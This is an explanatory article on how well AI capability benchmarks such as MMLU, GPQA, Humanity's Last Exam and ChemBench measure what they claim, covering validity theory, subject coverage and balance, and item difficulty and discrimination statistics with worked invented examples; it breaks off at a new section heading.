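# Subject coverage, question difficulty and discrimination in AI capability benchmarks

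## What a benchmark score is meant to show

An AI capability benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, used to measure what an AI model knows or can do. Many benchmarks for large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, resemble school exams. The questions are multiple-choice or short-answer, a program marks them, and the result is a percentage. Developers quote these percentages when they release a model, and researchers and policymakers use them to follow progress.

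People mostly use a benchmark score to judge something wider than a model's performance on the particular questions. Suppose a model scores 85% on a chemistry benchmark, and its developer concludes that "this model has graduate-level knowledge of chemistry". For the score to support that conclusion, the questions must sample chemistry in roughly the proportions a graduate chemist would recognise. A score on a set made up mostly of organic reactions is little evidence of what the model knows about spectroscopy. The questions must also be as hard as their makers say, because answering first-year questions shows only first-year knowledge, however the benchmark is labelled. The official answers must be right. Finally, the questions must separate models with different levels of knowledge. If a model with a graduate's knowledge and a model with a good school-leaver's knowledge would both score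 85%, that score is no evidence of graduate-level knowledge.

An item is one benchmark question together with its answer key, which is the answer the benchmark counts as correct, even if that answer is wrong. Researchers can run several models on every item and record a 1 where a model's answer matches the key and a 0 where it does not. The resulting table is called a response matrix. Here is an invented example with four models and six chemistry items.

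| Model | Item 1 (organic) | Item 2 (organic) | Item 3 (organic) | Item 4 (organic) | Item 5 (analytical) | Item 6 (physical) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33% |

A model's score is the mean of its results on the individual items. Announcements and league tables usually report this mean, while the item results often stay unpublished. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) objects that benchmark documentation tends to leave the definition of the measured ability implicit and to offer little item-level evidence.

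### Validity

Psychologists and examiners faced this problem long before computer scientists did. They use the word validity for the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation of a score. Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores and is "not a property of the test or assessment as such". He rejected the common textbook view that a test is itself valid if it measures what it should, because scores depend on who answers and in what setting as well as on the items. Scores on the same chemistry items might support the claim that a model can pass an undergraduate examination, but not the larger claim that students can rely on it for laboratory safety. They might also support a claim about one model but not about another whose training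 data included the questions.

Michael Kane turned this idea into a two-part procedure, which he developed at length in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies it to machine learning. The tester first writes an interpretation or use argument, which states the exact inference to be drawn from the score and the conditions under which it would hold. The tester then builds a validity argument by gathering evidence that those conditions hold.

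The inference usually breaks into a chain. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) recounts how a team that applied Kane's framework in 2008 to TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, arrived at six links. Carried over to the chemistry claim, they run roughly as follows:

1. Domain definition: the items represent the tasks that make up graduate chemistry.
2. Evaluation: the marking turns answers into correct scores, which a wrong answer key prevents.
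3. Generalization: the model would score about the same on another set of items of the same kind.
4. Explanation: chemical knowledge accounts for the score.
5. Extrapolation: the performance carries over to chemistry outside the test.
6. Utilization: the score justifies the decision someone wants to base on it.

Nobody can test every link equally well, so *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* recommends collecting evidence where the chain looks weakest. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* notes that a more general inference needs stronger conditions and more evidence. The claim that a model answered 85% of these items needs almost no evidence beyond a correct marking program, while the claim that it has graduate-level knowledge of chemistry depends on at least the first five links.

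In a rival definition, the psychometrician Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid for an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. On this account, a test's validity does not depend on whether anyone has collected evidence for it. A textbook chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, adopts Borsboom's account as the definition and Messick's as the working method, because different causal structures can produce identical responses, so the data alone cannot show which one is real. Its example is a coding benchmark with very stable scores that result from memory, because the items came from a tutorial site that the best-scoring models had seen in training.

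The evidential definition is easier to use when auditing a benchmark. But Borsboom's definition raises a difficult question about the chemistry claim, because "knowledge of chemistry" may not be a single ability. If it is a set of loosely related abilities, the 85% doesn't measure any single quantity.

### What is missing and what intrudes

Psychologists call the attribute a score is meant to measure a construct. Messick named two main threats to interpreting a score this way. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out important parts of the construct. In construct-irrelevant variance, something unrelated to the construct also affects the score. Messick thought both were present in every assessment.

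*A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (Mirza, Alampara and colleagues, 2025) introduces ChemBench, a benchmark of 2,788 question–answer pairs. The researchers built it partly because general test suites barely covered chemistry. Only two of the 204 tasks in BigBench, a widely used suite, concerned the subject. They put a subset of 236 questions to 19 chemists, and the strongest model then available, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored almost twice as high as the best human. But the model was right only 22% of the time on one type of analytical chemistry question, which asks how many signals a compound gives in a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum. The benchmark would not have revealed this weakness if it had left out analytical chemistry.

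Construct-irrelevant variance can lower or raise scores. Messick's example of construct-irrelevant difficulty, which lowers them, is a test of subject knowledge written in such heavy prose that poor readers fail it. Safety mechanisms had a similar effect on ChemBench, slightly lowering some scores by stopping models from answering certain questions that they may well have been able to answer. Construct-irrelevant easiness raises scores, as when a reading test uses a passage that some pupils already know.

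ChemBench probably has an example of that too. The models did poorly on chemical safety overall, but on questions sampled from the question bank for a German certification exam in handling dangerous chemicals, GPT-4 got 71% right and the human chemists 3%. Mirza and colleagues suspect that such questions lie close to the models' training text. They did not show memorisation directly, but they found that accuracy was unrelated to the complexity of the molecules in the questions, which is odd if the models were working from molecular structure. The models date from 2024, but treating a question-bank score as a general one is a problem for models of any age.

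It is not always obvious what counts as irrelevant, because that depends on the claim the score is meant to support. Messick noted that skill in communicating mathematical ideas is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but part of a test of "mathematical power". In the magnetic resonance questions, the chemists saw a drawing of each compound, whereas the models received a line of text that encodes its structure. Reading that text is part of the construct if the claim is that a model "can reason about molecular structure in standard notation", but the difference in format is a confounder if the scores are used to compare models with humans.

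The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter writes the structure of the problem as an equation. The response of model *i* to item *j* is

Y_ij = λ_j θ_i + γ_j N_i + z_ij

where θ_i is the model's standing on the construct, N_i is its standing on some nuisance factor such as a preference for option A, z_ij is whatever is peculiar to that one item, and λ_j and γ_j say how strongly the item depends on each factor. Average over many items and the z terms tend to cancel. The nuisance term does not, unless the γ values themselves average to zero. A longer test therefore gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Where testers can observe the nuisance they can remove it, for instance by shuffling the position of the correct option. Where they cannot, a single benchmark offers no way to tell N from θ.

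Underrepresentation is harder to detect because a missing item has no column in the response matrix. If a benchmark omits a branch of chemistry, no statistical analysis of the matrix will reveal the gap. Finding it requires comparing the items with an independent description of the subject.

### From MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

Makers of broad question sets have mostly worried instead that tests become too easy. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU after models had matched human performance on two earlier language benchmarks, GLUE and SuperGLUE, within about a year of each one's release. Students collected MMLU's 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from free online sources, and the best version of GPT-3 averaged 43.9%. By March 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, and a year later the leading models all scored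 close to that. GPQA, the "Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark", covers fewer subjects in more depth. According to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), experts wrote its 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and skilled non-experts answered 34% correctly. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt MMLU with harder questions and up to ten answer options instead of four, which widened the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo from one percentage point to nine. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) made *Humanity's Last Exam* because, they wrote, models now scored over 90% on MMLU. They gathered 2,500 questions that the leading models of the day had failed to answer correctly, and OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% on the new set.

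Harder questions address only one of the conditions on the chemistry claim. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the Humanity's Last Exam paper published in Nature, says that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions but would not alone suggest that a model can do research autonomously. This is close to what Kane asks for, because it states both the inference and its limit.

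### How often benchmark makers argue for validity

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how common such care is. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, from 2018 to 2024 for three conferences and from 2020 to 2024 for the other three. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, then screened the abstracts and reduced the number to 522. On a sample of 50 papers that humans had also sorted, it found eight of the nine relevant papers and wrongly included two others. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining papers and kept 445.

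One reviewer answered a long questionnaire about each paper, covering the ability under test, the tasks, the scoring and the claims. A second reviewer mapped the answers onto a shorter list of options, and the first checked the result. By this count, 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, although nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark measured what they intended, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

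Bean and colleagues recorded how benchmark makers sampled items, but did not count how many justified their sampling. The makers relied entirely on readily available data in 12.3% of benchmarks and partly on such data in another 27.0%. At least some targeted sampling, in which the makers define a range of tasks and deliberately choose items from it, appeared in 55.2%, and random sampling in 17.1%.

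Two reviewers independently coded a random 46 of the papers, and their agreement was uneven. They agreed 53.7% of the time on whether a paper defines its target, compared with 50% expected by chance. The corresponding kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 at perfect agreement, is 0.073. Kappa is 0.122 for the sampling method and 0.305 for whether a paper argues for validity. The 78.2% is therefore a rough indication at best. The 16.0% is probably more reliable, since it is easy to check whether a paper includes error bars, but Bean and colleagues published no agreement figure for that question.

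The review also misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review. It would even have missed MMLU, because that paper's title and abstract contain neither "benchmark" nor "language model".

If the 448 items of GPQA are treated as a random sample of possible questions, a score of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 4.6 percentage points in either direction, which is larger than many announced improvements.

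### Three properties behind one average

The chemistry claim depends on three properties that an auditor can examine. Subject coverage is how fully, and in what proportions, the items sample the subjects that a benchmark's makers say it tests. Difficulty is how hard an item is, and discrimination is how well an item separates stronger models from weaker ones. Errors in the answer key distort measurements of difficulty and discrimination.

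An average can hide a fault in any of them, as the invented matrix shows. If items 1 to 4 came from a first-year course, model A has answered no graduate-level question correctly and still scores 67%. Every model answers item 1 correctly, so it raises all their scores without helping to distinguish them. Only D, which does worst on the other items, gives the official answer to item 6. If that answer is wrong and the other three models all gave the correct one, correcting the key moves C from 33% to 50% and D from 33% to 17%.

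Coverage also affects the comparison. Models A and B tie, but four of the six items are organic chemistry. If the three branches counted equally (with the original keys), A would score 33% and B 58%. An average on a full-size benchmark can also hide differences between subjects. GPT-3 averaged 43.9% on MMLU, but its subject scores ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry, where random guessing earns 25%.

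## Subject coverage

Before anyone writes questions for an exam, the exam board draws up a blueprint, a table that lists the topics and gives each one a weight. The blueprint for a chemistry exam might allot 30% of the marks to organic chemistry, 30% to physical, 25% to inorganic and 15% to analytical. By this standard, a benchmark has good subject coverage if its items roughly match the blueprint's weights and each topic has enough items for a usable score.

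The papers that introduced MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam report how the finished questions divide between subjects, but neither they nor the MMLU paper give target proportions. An auditor therefore has to use an outside blueprint, such as a university syllabus or the US school science standards with which one benchmark is aligned. The right blueprint depends on the claim being checked. For "graduate-level knowledge of chemistry", the auditor needs a blueprint of graduate chemistry. For a claim about "science", the auditor needs one that sets the relative weights of chemistry, physics and biology, and reasonable people will disagree about those weights.

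Subject coverage has three parts. Breadth is the number of subjects with at least one item, depth is the number of items in each subject, and balance is how evenly the items are divided among subjects. A benchmark with one item in each of 200 subjects is broad and perfectly balanced, but it has too little depth to support a conclusion about any one subject.

### Counting the items

MMLU has 57 subjects, and Hendrycks and colleagues set a minimum of 100 test questions for each, which they noted is longer than most exams for people. The subjects still differ greatly in size. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) counted the items in 56 of them after some data cleaning. The median subject had 173 items, while college physics had 91 and professional law had 1,534.

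Some of the 57 subjects are closely related, such as high school and college chemistry, so grouping them gives a better picture of coverage. Wang and colleagues sorted 13,937 MMLU questions into 14 disciplines when they built MMLU-Pro. The table compares their counts, with some disciplines merged, with the shares that *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives for the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The item numbers for Humanity's Last Exam are approximate because they are calculated from rounded percentages.

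| Subject group | MMLU | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,063 (7.6%) | 1,025 (41%) |
| Physics | 629 (4.5%) | 225 (9%) |
| Chemistry | 303 (2.2%) | 175 (7%) |
| Biology and medicine | 2,016 (14.5%) | 275 (11%) |
| Computer science | 412 (3.0%) | 250 (10%) |
| Engineering | 145 (1.0%) | 100 (4%) |
| Everything else | 9,369 (67.2%) | 450 (18%) |

Chemistry's share of Humanity's Last Exam is three times its share of MMLU, but it has fewer items. Its 175 items are enough for a tolerable overall chemistry score. At 25% accuracy, the standard error is about 3.3 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for mathematics. Scores for individual branches of chemistry are less precise. If the items divide evenly among four branches, each branch has about 44 items and a standard error of 6.5 points. Removing any items with wrong answer keys would leave fewer still.

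MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines, including 1,351 (11.2%) in mathematics. GPQA Diamond is much narrower, with 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Its makers chose them from GPQA's 448 because both expert annotators answered them correctly and most non-expert validators did not.

GPQA Diamond is usually reported to have 19 biology questions. If that is right, a model that scores 90% on them has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 19) = 0.069, or about 7 points, and each question changes the score by more than 5 points. For a model with 17 of the 19 correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 97% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). On all 198 questions, the standard error at 90% is only about 2 points, so the overall score is fairly precise, unlike the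 biology score.

The makers favoured questions that non-experts get wrong even with half an hour and internet access, so the 19 questions are not the random sample of biology that even this calculation assumes. Parts of biology that are easy to look up will tend to be missing, however many questions the makers start with.

### Normalised entropy

A single number for balance would make benchmarks easier to compare. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, use normalised entropy for this purpose. If a share p of the items falls in each category and there are k categories, then

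H = −Σ p ln p / ln k

where the sum runs over the categories and an empty category adds nothing. H is 1 if all the categories have equal shares and 0 if one category has everything.

Islam and colleagues introduce FLAME, a system that generates benchmark questions from textbooks using a procedure close to an exam board's. An expert chose the textbooks and helped to turn their parts and chapters into a two-level list of topics, which took a few hours. Language models then wrote and checked questions chapter by chapter. For comparison, GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, assigned questions from existing benchmarks to the same topics, and experts reviewed a sample of the assignments. The paper reports normalised entropy, which measures how evenly questions are spread across topics and equals 1 when the spread is perfectly even. In machine learning, it was 0.675 for 21 questions from Humanity's Last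 Exam, 0.809 for 85 from MMLU-Pro and 0.979 for FLAME's 970. In corporate finance, it was 0.997 for FLAME and between 0.60 and 0.84 for three existing finance benchmarks.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older benchmarks. FLAME's questions came from the same list of chapters that the researchers then used to measure coverage, so a high value was almost guaranteed. The small sets may also have been unable to reach 1. When n items are spread over k categories and k is larger than n, the highest possible value is ln n / ln k. For example, 21 items spread over 50 chapters could reach 0.78 at most. Still, the result shows that a score on those 21 items does not represent a model's knowledge of machine learning as a whole.

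A deeper problem with H is that it can suggest good balance when coverage is uneven. Humanity's Last Exam has eight categories: the six named in the table, humanities and social science (9%), and "other" (9%). For these shares, −Σ p ln p is 1.804 and ln 8 is 2.079, so H is 0.87, even though mathematics has almost six times as many items as chemistry.

H does not depend on which categories have the larger shares, so swapping the shares of mathematics and chemistry leaves it at 0.87. Removing chemistry and giving its 7% to physics lowers H only to 0.81. H also does not depend on the total number of items, so eight questions, one per category, give the maximum of 1. If all 175 chemistry items were about organic reactions, H over these eight categories would not change.

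Where a blueprint exists, a more direct measure is the share of items that would have to change category to match it. This equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and target shares. If the target for Humanity's Last Exam were equal shares across its eight categories, 28.5% of the items would have to move, all of them from mathematics. This measure can be used with any target, whereas normalised entropy always compares against equal shares, which few exam boards would choose.

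### Weighting the subjects

The balance of subjects matters because it sets each subject's weight in the average score. Suppose model A scores 60% in mathematics and 40% in chemistry, and model B scores 50% and 55%. If mathematics and chemistry are weighted 41 to 7, as in Humanity's Last Exam, A leads by about 57% to 51%. With equal weights, B leads by 52.5% to 50%. A leads whenever mathematics has more than 60% of the weight.

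Two kinds of average are common. A micro average is the mean over all items, so a subject's weight is its share of the items. A macro average is the mean of the subject scores, so every subject has the same weight. Both are used for MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues computed accuracy over all the questions. According to Xie and colleagues, the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the model-sharing company Hugging Face, averaged the subject scores. Professional law has about 11% of the weight in the micro average and under 2% in the macro average. The 19 subjects in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) together have 22% in the micro average and 33% in the macro average.

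The way subjects are weighted often makes little difference to the overall score. GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU is a micro average, and the plain mean of its scores in the benchmark's four broad groups is 44.2%. Weighting matters when models are much stronger in some subjects than in others. In Wang and colleagues' MMLU-Pro results, InternMath-20B-Plus, a model specialised in mathematics, scored 37.1% overall, and the general-purpose Llama-2-70B scored 37.5%. InternMath led in mathematics by 56.1% to 26.8%, and Llama led in history by 45.9% to 20.5%. A modest change in the weight of either subject would determine which model scores higher overall.

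Macro averages weight every subject equally, so a benchmark maker who splits chemistry into two subjects doubles its weight relative to each of the others. They also give more influence to small subjects, whose scores are noisier. For a model that scores 90% in each subject of GPQA Diamond, giving biology a third of the weight raises the standard error of the average from 2.1 to 2.7 percentage points, assuming physics and chemistry divide the 179 non-biology questions about equally. Developers can avoid choosing between averages by publishing each subject's score and question count, so that readers can apply weights that fit their own purpose.

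### One ability or several

Subject coverage would matter much less if models that are good at one subject were good at all the others. If a single general ability accounts for the scores in every subject, a benchmark with hardly any chemistry will rank models almost as a chemistry exam would. In 1904, Charles Spearman proposed that a common factor of general intelligence explained people's results on different tests. His work led to factor analysis, a family of methods for finding a small number of hidden quantities that could account for the correlations among many scores.

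A good deal of evidence supports a general factor in language models. Xie and colleagues studied the answers of 4,272 models to MMLU. The correlation between scores in any two subjects ranged from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916. They also ranked the models by estimated overall ability and compared this ranking with the ranking in each subject. The rank correlation was 0.996 for high school biology, 0.964 for college chemistry and 0.928 for college physics. Studies that compare whole benchmarks give similar results. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the figure is 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks of general knowledge, science, mathematics and coding.

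Correlations between subjects depend heavily on which models are in the sample. About 98% of the models in the MMLU data are community-made variants, most of them built on a few closely related base models, and they range from 1 billion to 238 billion parameters. Across that range, large models beat small ones at nearly everything. People who consult a benchmark usually want to compare a few models near the top, which differ much less in general ability. If two subjects correlate at 0.916, models with the same score in one still vary in the other by √(1 − 0.916²) = 0.40 standard deviations. That variation may be large compared with the gap between the first and fifth models, even though it is small compared with the gap between the best and worst of 4,000.

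The method also partly accounts for the high rank correlations. Xie and colleagues pull each subject's estimates towards the overall ability to stabilise the estimates for subjects with few items, and the correlation is 1.000 for several subjects. Even so, it is only 0.697 for global facts and 0.442 for college mathematics. Those low values could reflect separate abilities or noisy scores on hard questions.

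A ranking that assumed a single ability across all subjects correlated at 0.938 with the more flexible ranking, but 271 models ranked more than 1,000 places lower in it. These models had done especially well on certain items in subjects such as moral scenarios, professional law and elementary mathematics. Their falls suggest that the subjects test separate abilities, but some of the changes in rank may reflect memorised test items. Of the top 20 models in the flexible ranking, 17 come from a single series whose results leaderboard users had already questioned, and all 17 ranked lower when a single ability was assumed.

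Sharma, Nadela and Matteson make the boldest case for a single ability in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*. They analysed the answers of 29 models to 428 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam and concluded that the exam measures one general reasoning factor. Their main evidence is a McDonald's omega coefficient of 0.998, on a scale from 0 to 1. But they calculated it from a statistical model that already assumes a single factor, and with so many questions it will be close to 1 almost regardless of how strong that factor is. If the factor explained only 9% of the variance in each question, the coefficient would still be 0.98.

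Sharma and colleagues found that subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns of response. In the four subjects with at least 50 items, a model's ability in that subject correlated with its overall ability at 0.81 to 0.87. These correlations are somewhat inflated because each subject's items also count towards the overall estimate. Chemistry had only 22 items, too few for them to interpret.

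Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, tested the one-ability assumption more directly. They fitted a statistical model to the answers of 1,000 AI models, with one ability for the 3,153 items in MMLU's STEM categories and another for the remaining 10,889. The two abilities correlated at 0.965, but the two-ability model still predicted held-out answers better than a one-ability model. Of the 50 best AI models overall, 46 were also among the 50 best outside STEM, but only 39 were among the 50 best in STEM.

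Much of that difference comes from the smaller number of STEM items. About 14% of the top 50 lost their place in sets of the same size made of randomly chosen items, compared with 22% for STEM. The figure was also 22% in similar sets made of whole subjects chosen at random, so STEM results differ from the total no more than results for other groups of subjects do. This weakens the case for a distinct STEM ability. It also gives more reason to consider coverage, since restricting the test to one such group of subjects can replace about a fifth of the top 50.

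Models may also have several abilities that do not correspond to subjects. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier factor analyses that disagree. One, of 29 models, found moderately correlated factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The other found a general factor that accounts for 65.6% of the variance and a second factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* analyses MMLU-Pro item by item and finds four main factors, which resemble kinds of work: multi-step quantitative modelling, recall with simple reasoning, conceptual explanation, and judgement about cases. Within both physics and psychology, items differed substantially in how they related to these factors. The factors' names are tentative, because GPT-5 proposed them and the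 researchers then revised them. If the pattern holds, a blueprint for a chemistry benchmark should list kinds of task as well as topics.

On balance, this evidence favours a strong general factor alongside weaker specific ones. Thin chemistry coverage therefore probably matters little for ranking a large and varied group of models. It matters more for claims about chemistry itself, because correlations between subjects describe how models rank, not how much they know. Models can all be weak in the same subject even when their scores correlate strongly across subjects. Nine of GPT-3's ten weakest MMLU subjects were STEM subjects heavy in mathematics or calculation, and OpenAI's o1-preview ranked first on ChemBench while failing most of the questions on magnetic resonance signals.

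A new model may not follow the correlation between subjects seen in past models, for example if its developer trained it mostly on mathematics. Researchers have to ask it chemistry questions to find out. With too few of these questions, as in the 428-item study of Humanity's Last Exam, they cannot test whether chemistry is a separate ability, so they cannot use the general factor to justify the shortage.

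### Why some subjects get so few items

A subject's share of a benchmark depends partly on how many questions are available. MMLU's free sources included practice tests for graduate admission and medical licensing, and it put subjects without thousands of free questions into a group called "Other". Law makes up 12.6% of MMLU by the grouped count. In *SuperGPQA* (2025), a benchmark of 26,529 questions in 285 subfields, law has 656 questions, or 2.5%, while science, engineering and medicine together have 77.2%. The paper attributes this uneven spread to how its questions were collected and validated.

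Selecting questions for difficulty also changes the balance of subjects. To make MMLU-Pro harder, Wang and colleagues removed every MMLU question that more than four of eight smaller models answered correctly. This removed 60% of the business questions and 16% of the mathematics questions, and raised the share of mathematics from 7.6% to 11.1%. They then added questions from a website of STEM problems and from two existing collections of theorem and college science problems. The website supplied 93% of the engineering questions in the finished benchmark, and law, history, philosophy and health got no new questions.

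Writing original questions removes the dependence on free material, but it requires experts, so coverage depends on who takes part. Nearly 1,000 people contributed to Humanity's Last Exam. The organisers offered co-authorship and a prize pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. They say they emphasised mathematics to test deep reasoning that applies across many fields, so its 41% share of the questions is partly deliberate. That share is reasonable for a test of reasoning, but it is a problem if people read the total score as a measure of general scientific knowledge.

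Automatic marking narrows coverage further. The organisers required short, easily verified answers and prohibited open-ended questions, which leaves little room for planning a synthesis or designing an experiment. They also barred content related to weapons of mass destruction, which probably excludes some chemistry and biology. Reusing only the questions that are easiest to mark can shift the balance again. Sharma and colleagues analysed a text-only multiple-choice set after dropping the items that no model answered correctly. In that set, mathematics falls from 41% to 18%, and biology and medicine rise from 11% to 29%.

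Generating questions by machine makes it cheap to cover many topics. Islam and colleagues produced 1,854 questions from 84 textbook chapters for $515. Experts found wrong answers in 3 of 100 randomly chosen machine learning questions and in none of 102 finance questions. But each question took them about 24 minutes to check, and at that rate the whole set would take about 750 hours.

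## Item analysis

Checking every question by hand is slow, as the experts who reviewed FLAME found, and item analysis is a quick way to choose which questions to check first. An analyst needs only the response matrix to compute the share of models that get each item right and the item's discrimination. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position* how makers of exams for people try out new items on a representative sample before the real exam, then revise or replace the ones that produce odd results.

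The invented matrix below has six models and five items. Suppose that extensive testing elsewhere has shown M1 to be the strongest model and M6 the weakest.

| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Total | Total without Q5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| M2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| M3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| M4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| M5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
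| M6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The top four models tie, although M1 and M2 are stronger than M3 and M4. They tie because only the four weaker models get Q5 right. Without Q5, the models are in the correct order by total score.

### Proportion correct

The proportion correct for item *i* is

p_i = (number of models that answer item *i* correctly) / (number of models)

which gives 1.00 for Q1, 0.67 for Q2, 0.33 for Q3, 0 for Q4 and 0.67 for Q5. Exam manuals often call p the "difficulty index", even though a high value means an easy item.

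University of Florida's *Module 4c Difficulty and Discrimination* (2019) gives 0.25 to 0.75 as the standard range for item difficulty. Items of middling difficulty are useful because they separate more pairs of models. Q2 separates each of four models from each of two others, which is 8 of the 15 pairs, while Q1 and Q4 separate none. An item can separate at most 9 pairs, which happens when three models are right and three are wrong.

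Guessing raises the ideal proportion of correct answers. For true-false questions, the University of Texas at Austin's *Interpreting Test Results* gives 0.75 as the ideal, halfway between the 0.5 expected from guessing and a perfect score. The same rule would give about 0.63 for MMLU's four-option questions and 0.55 for questions with ten options.

Proportion correct can't distinguish a good item from a bad one. Q2 and Q5 both have a proportion correct of 0.67, but the strongest models get Q2 right and Q5 wrong.

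### The upper-minus-lower index

The simplest measure of discrimination compares the top of the ranking with the bottom. Florida State University gives teachers the steps. Rank the test takers by total score, take an upper and a lower group of equal size, and count the correct answers in each. Then

D_i = (U_i − L_i) / n

where U_i and L_i are the two counts and n is the size of one group. D runs from −1 to 1. The groups are usually the top and bottom 27%, a figure that goes back to the statistician Truman Kelley, who showed in 1939 that it works best when scores follow a normal distribution.

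With six models, 27% rounds to two models per group. M5 and M6 form the lower group, but M1, M2, M3 and M4 tie for the two places in the upper group. If the analyst picks M1 and M2, D is 1 for Q3 and −1 for Q5. Picking M3 and M4 instead gives a D of 0 for both items, so Q5 looks uninformative rather than faulty. Ranking the models without Q5 breaks the tie in favour of M1 and M2. D is then 1 for Q2 and Q3, 0 for Q1 and Q4, and −1 for Q5.

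### The item-rest correlation

D ignores the models in the middle, which PowerSchool's *Understand the Statistics*, a manual for school software, puts at 46% of test takers. A correlation uses them all. The item-rest correlation is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the results on one item and the score on all the other items:

r_i = Σ (x_mi − p_i)(R_mi − R̄_i) / √[Σ (x_mi − p_i)² · Σ (R_mi − R̄_i)²]

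x_mi is 1 if model *m* answers item *i* correctly and 0 if not. R_mi is the model's rest score, which is its total minus x_mi, R̄_i is the mean rest score, and the sums are over the models. For Q5 the rest scores are 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. The numerator is −2 and the denominator is √(4/3 × 4) = 2.31, so r is −0.87.

Some manuals use the full total instead of the rest score, which correlates the item partly with itself. In a short test this matters a lot:

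| Item | Correlation with total | Item-rest correlation | Item-rest correlation after dropping Q5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| Q2 | 1.00 | undefined | 0.50 |
| Q3 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Q4 | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| Q5 | −0.50 | −0.87 | (dropped) |

The item-rest correlation is undefined for Q1 and Q4 because every model gets the same result on each, and for Q2 because all six models have a rest score of 2 when Q5 is in the test. Q3 is a sound item, but its correlation is negative because Q5 makes up so much of its rest score. An analyst should therefore remove or repair the worst item first and then recompute the correlations for the others. In a test of a thousand items, one bad item hardly changes the rest score, but a fault that many items share can still change it noticeably.

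A negative discrimination value is a reason to read the item, since the value alone doesn't identify the cause. The answer key may be wrong, the wording may be ambiguous, or the question may mislead only knowledgeable models. Stanford AIMS Lab reports that flagging items with odd statistics has found genuine errors with up to 84% precision.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Weber State University's *Compute Discrimination Index* gives a widely used scale for D. Items below 0.10 need deleting or revising, and those from 0.10 to 0.19 could be improved. Items are reasonably good from 0.20, good from 0.30 and very good from 0.40. The university takes the scale from a 1999 textbook, which took it from a 1981 textbook by Hopkins and Stanley.

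These are rules of thumb for classroom tests, and they vary. The University of Texas at Austin applies the same thresholds of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 to a different statistic, the correlation with the total. PowerSchool calls a correlation of 0.30 excellent. Florida State University reserves "very good" for a D of 0.6. *Postexamination item analysis of undergraduate pediatric multiple-choice questions exam*, a medical school's study of its own exam, classes values from 0 to 0.2 as poor.

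A fixed threshold for D also penalizes easy and hard items. If the groups are the top and bottom halves of the panel and 90% of models answer an item correctly, D cannot exceed 0.20, even when every wrong answer comes from the bottom half. The University of Delaware advises comparing each item's D with the maximum possible for its proportion correct.

A panel of AI models that ranges from tiny ones to the best available raises item correlations, just as it raises correlations between subjects. An item can easily pass 0.40 on such a panel and still be useless for comparing the leading models. The only rule that carries over well to AI models is to inspect items with clearly negative correlations.

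### Changing the model panel

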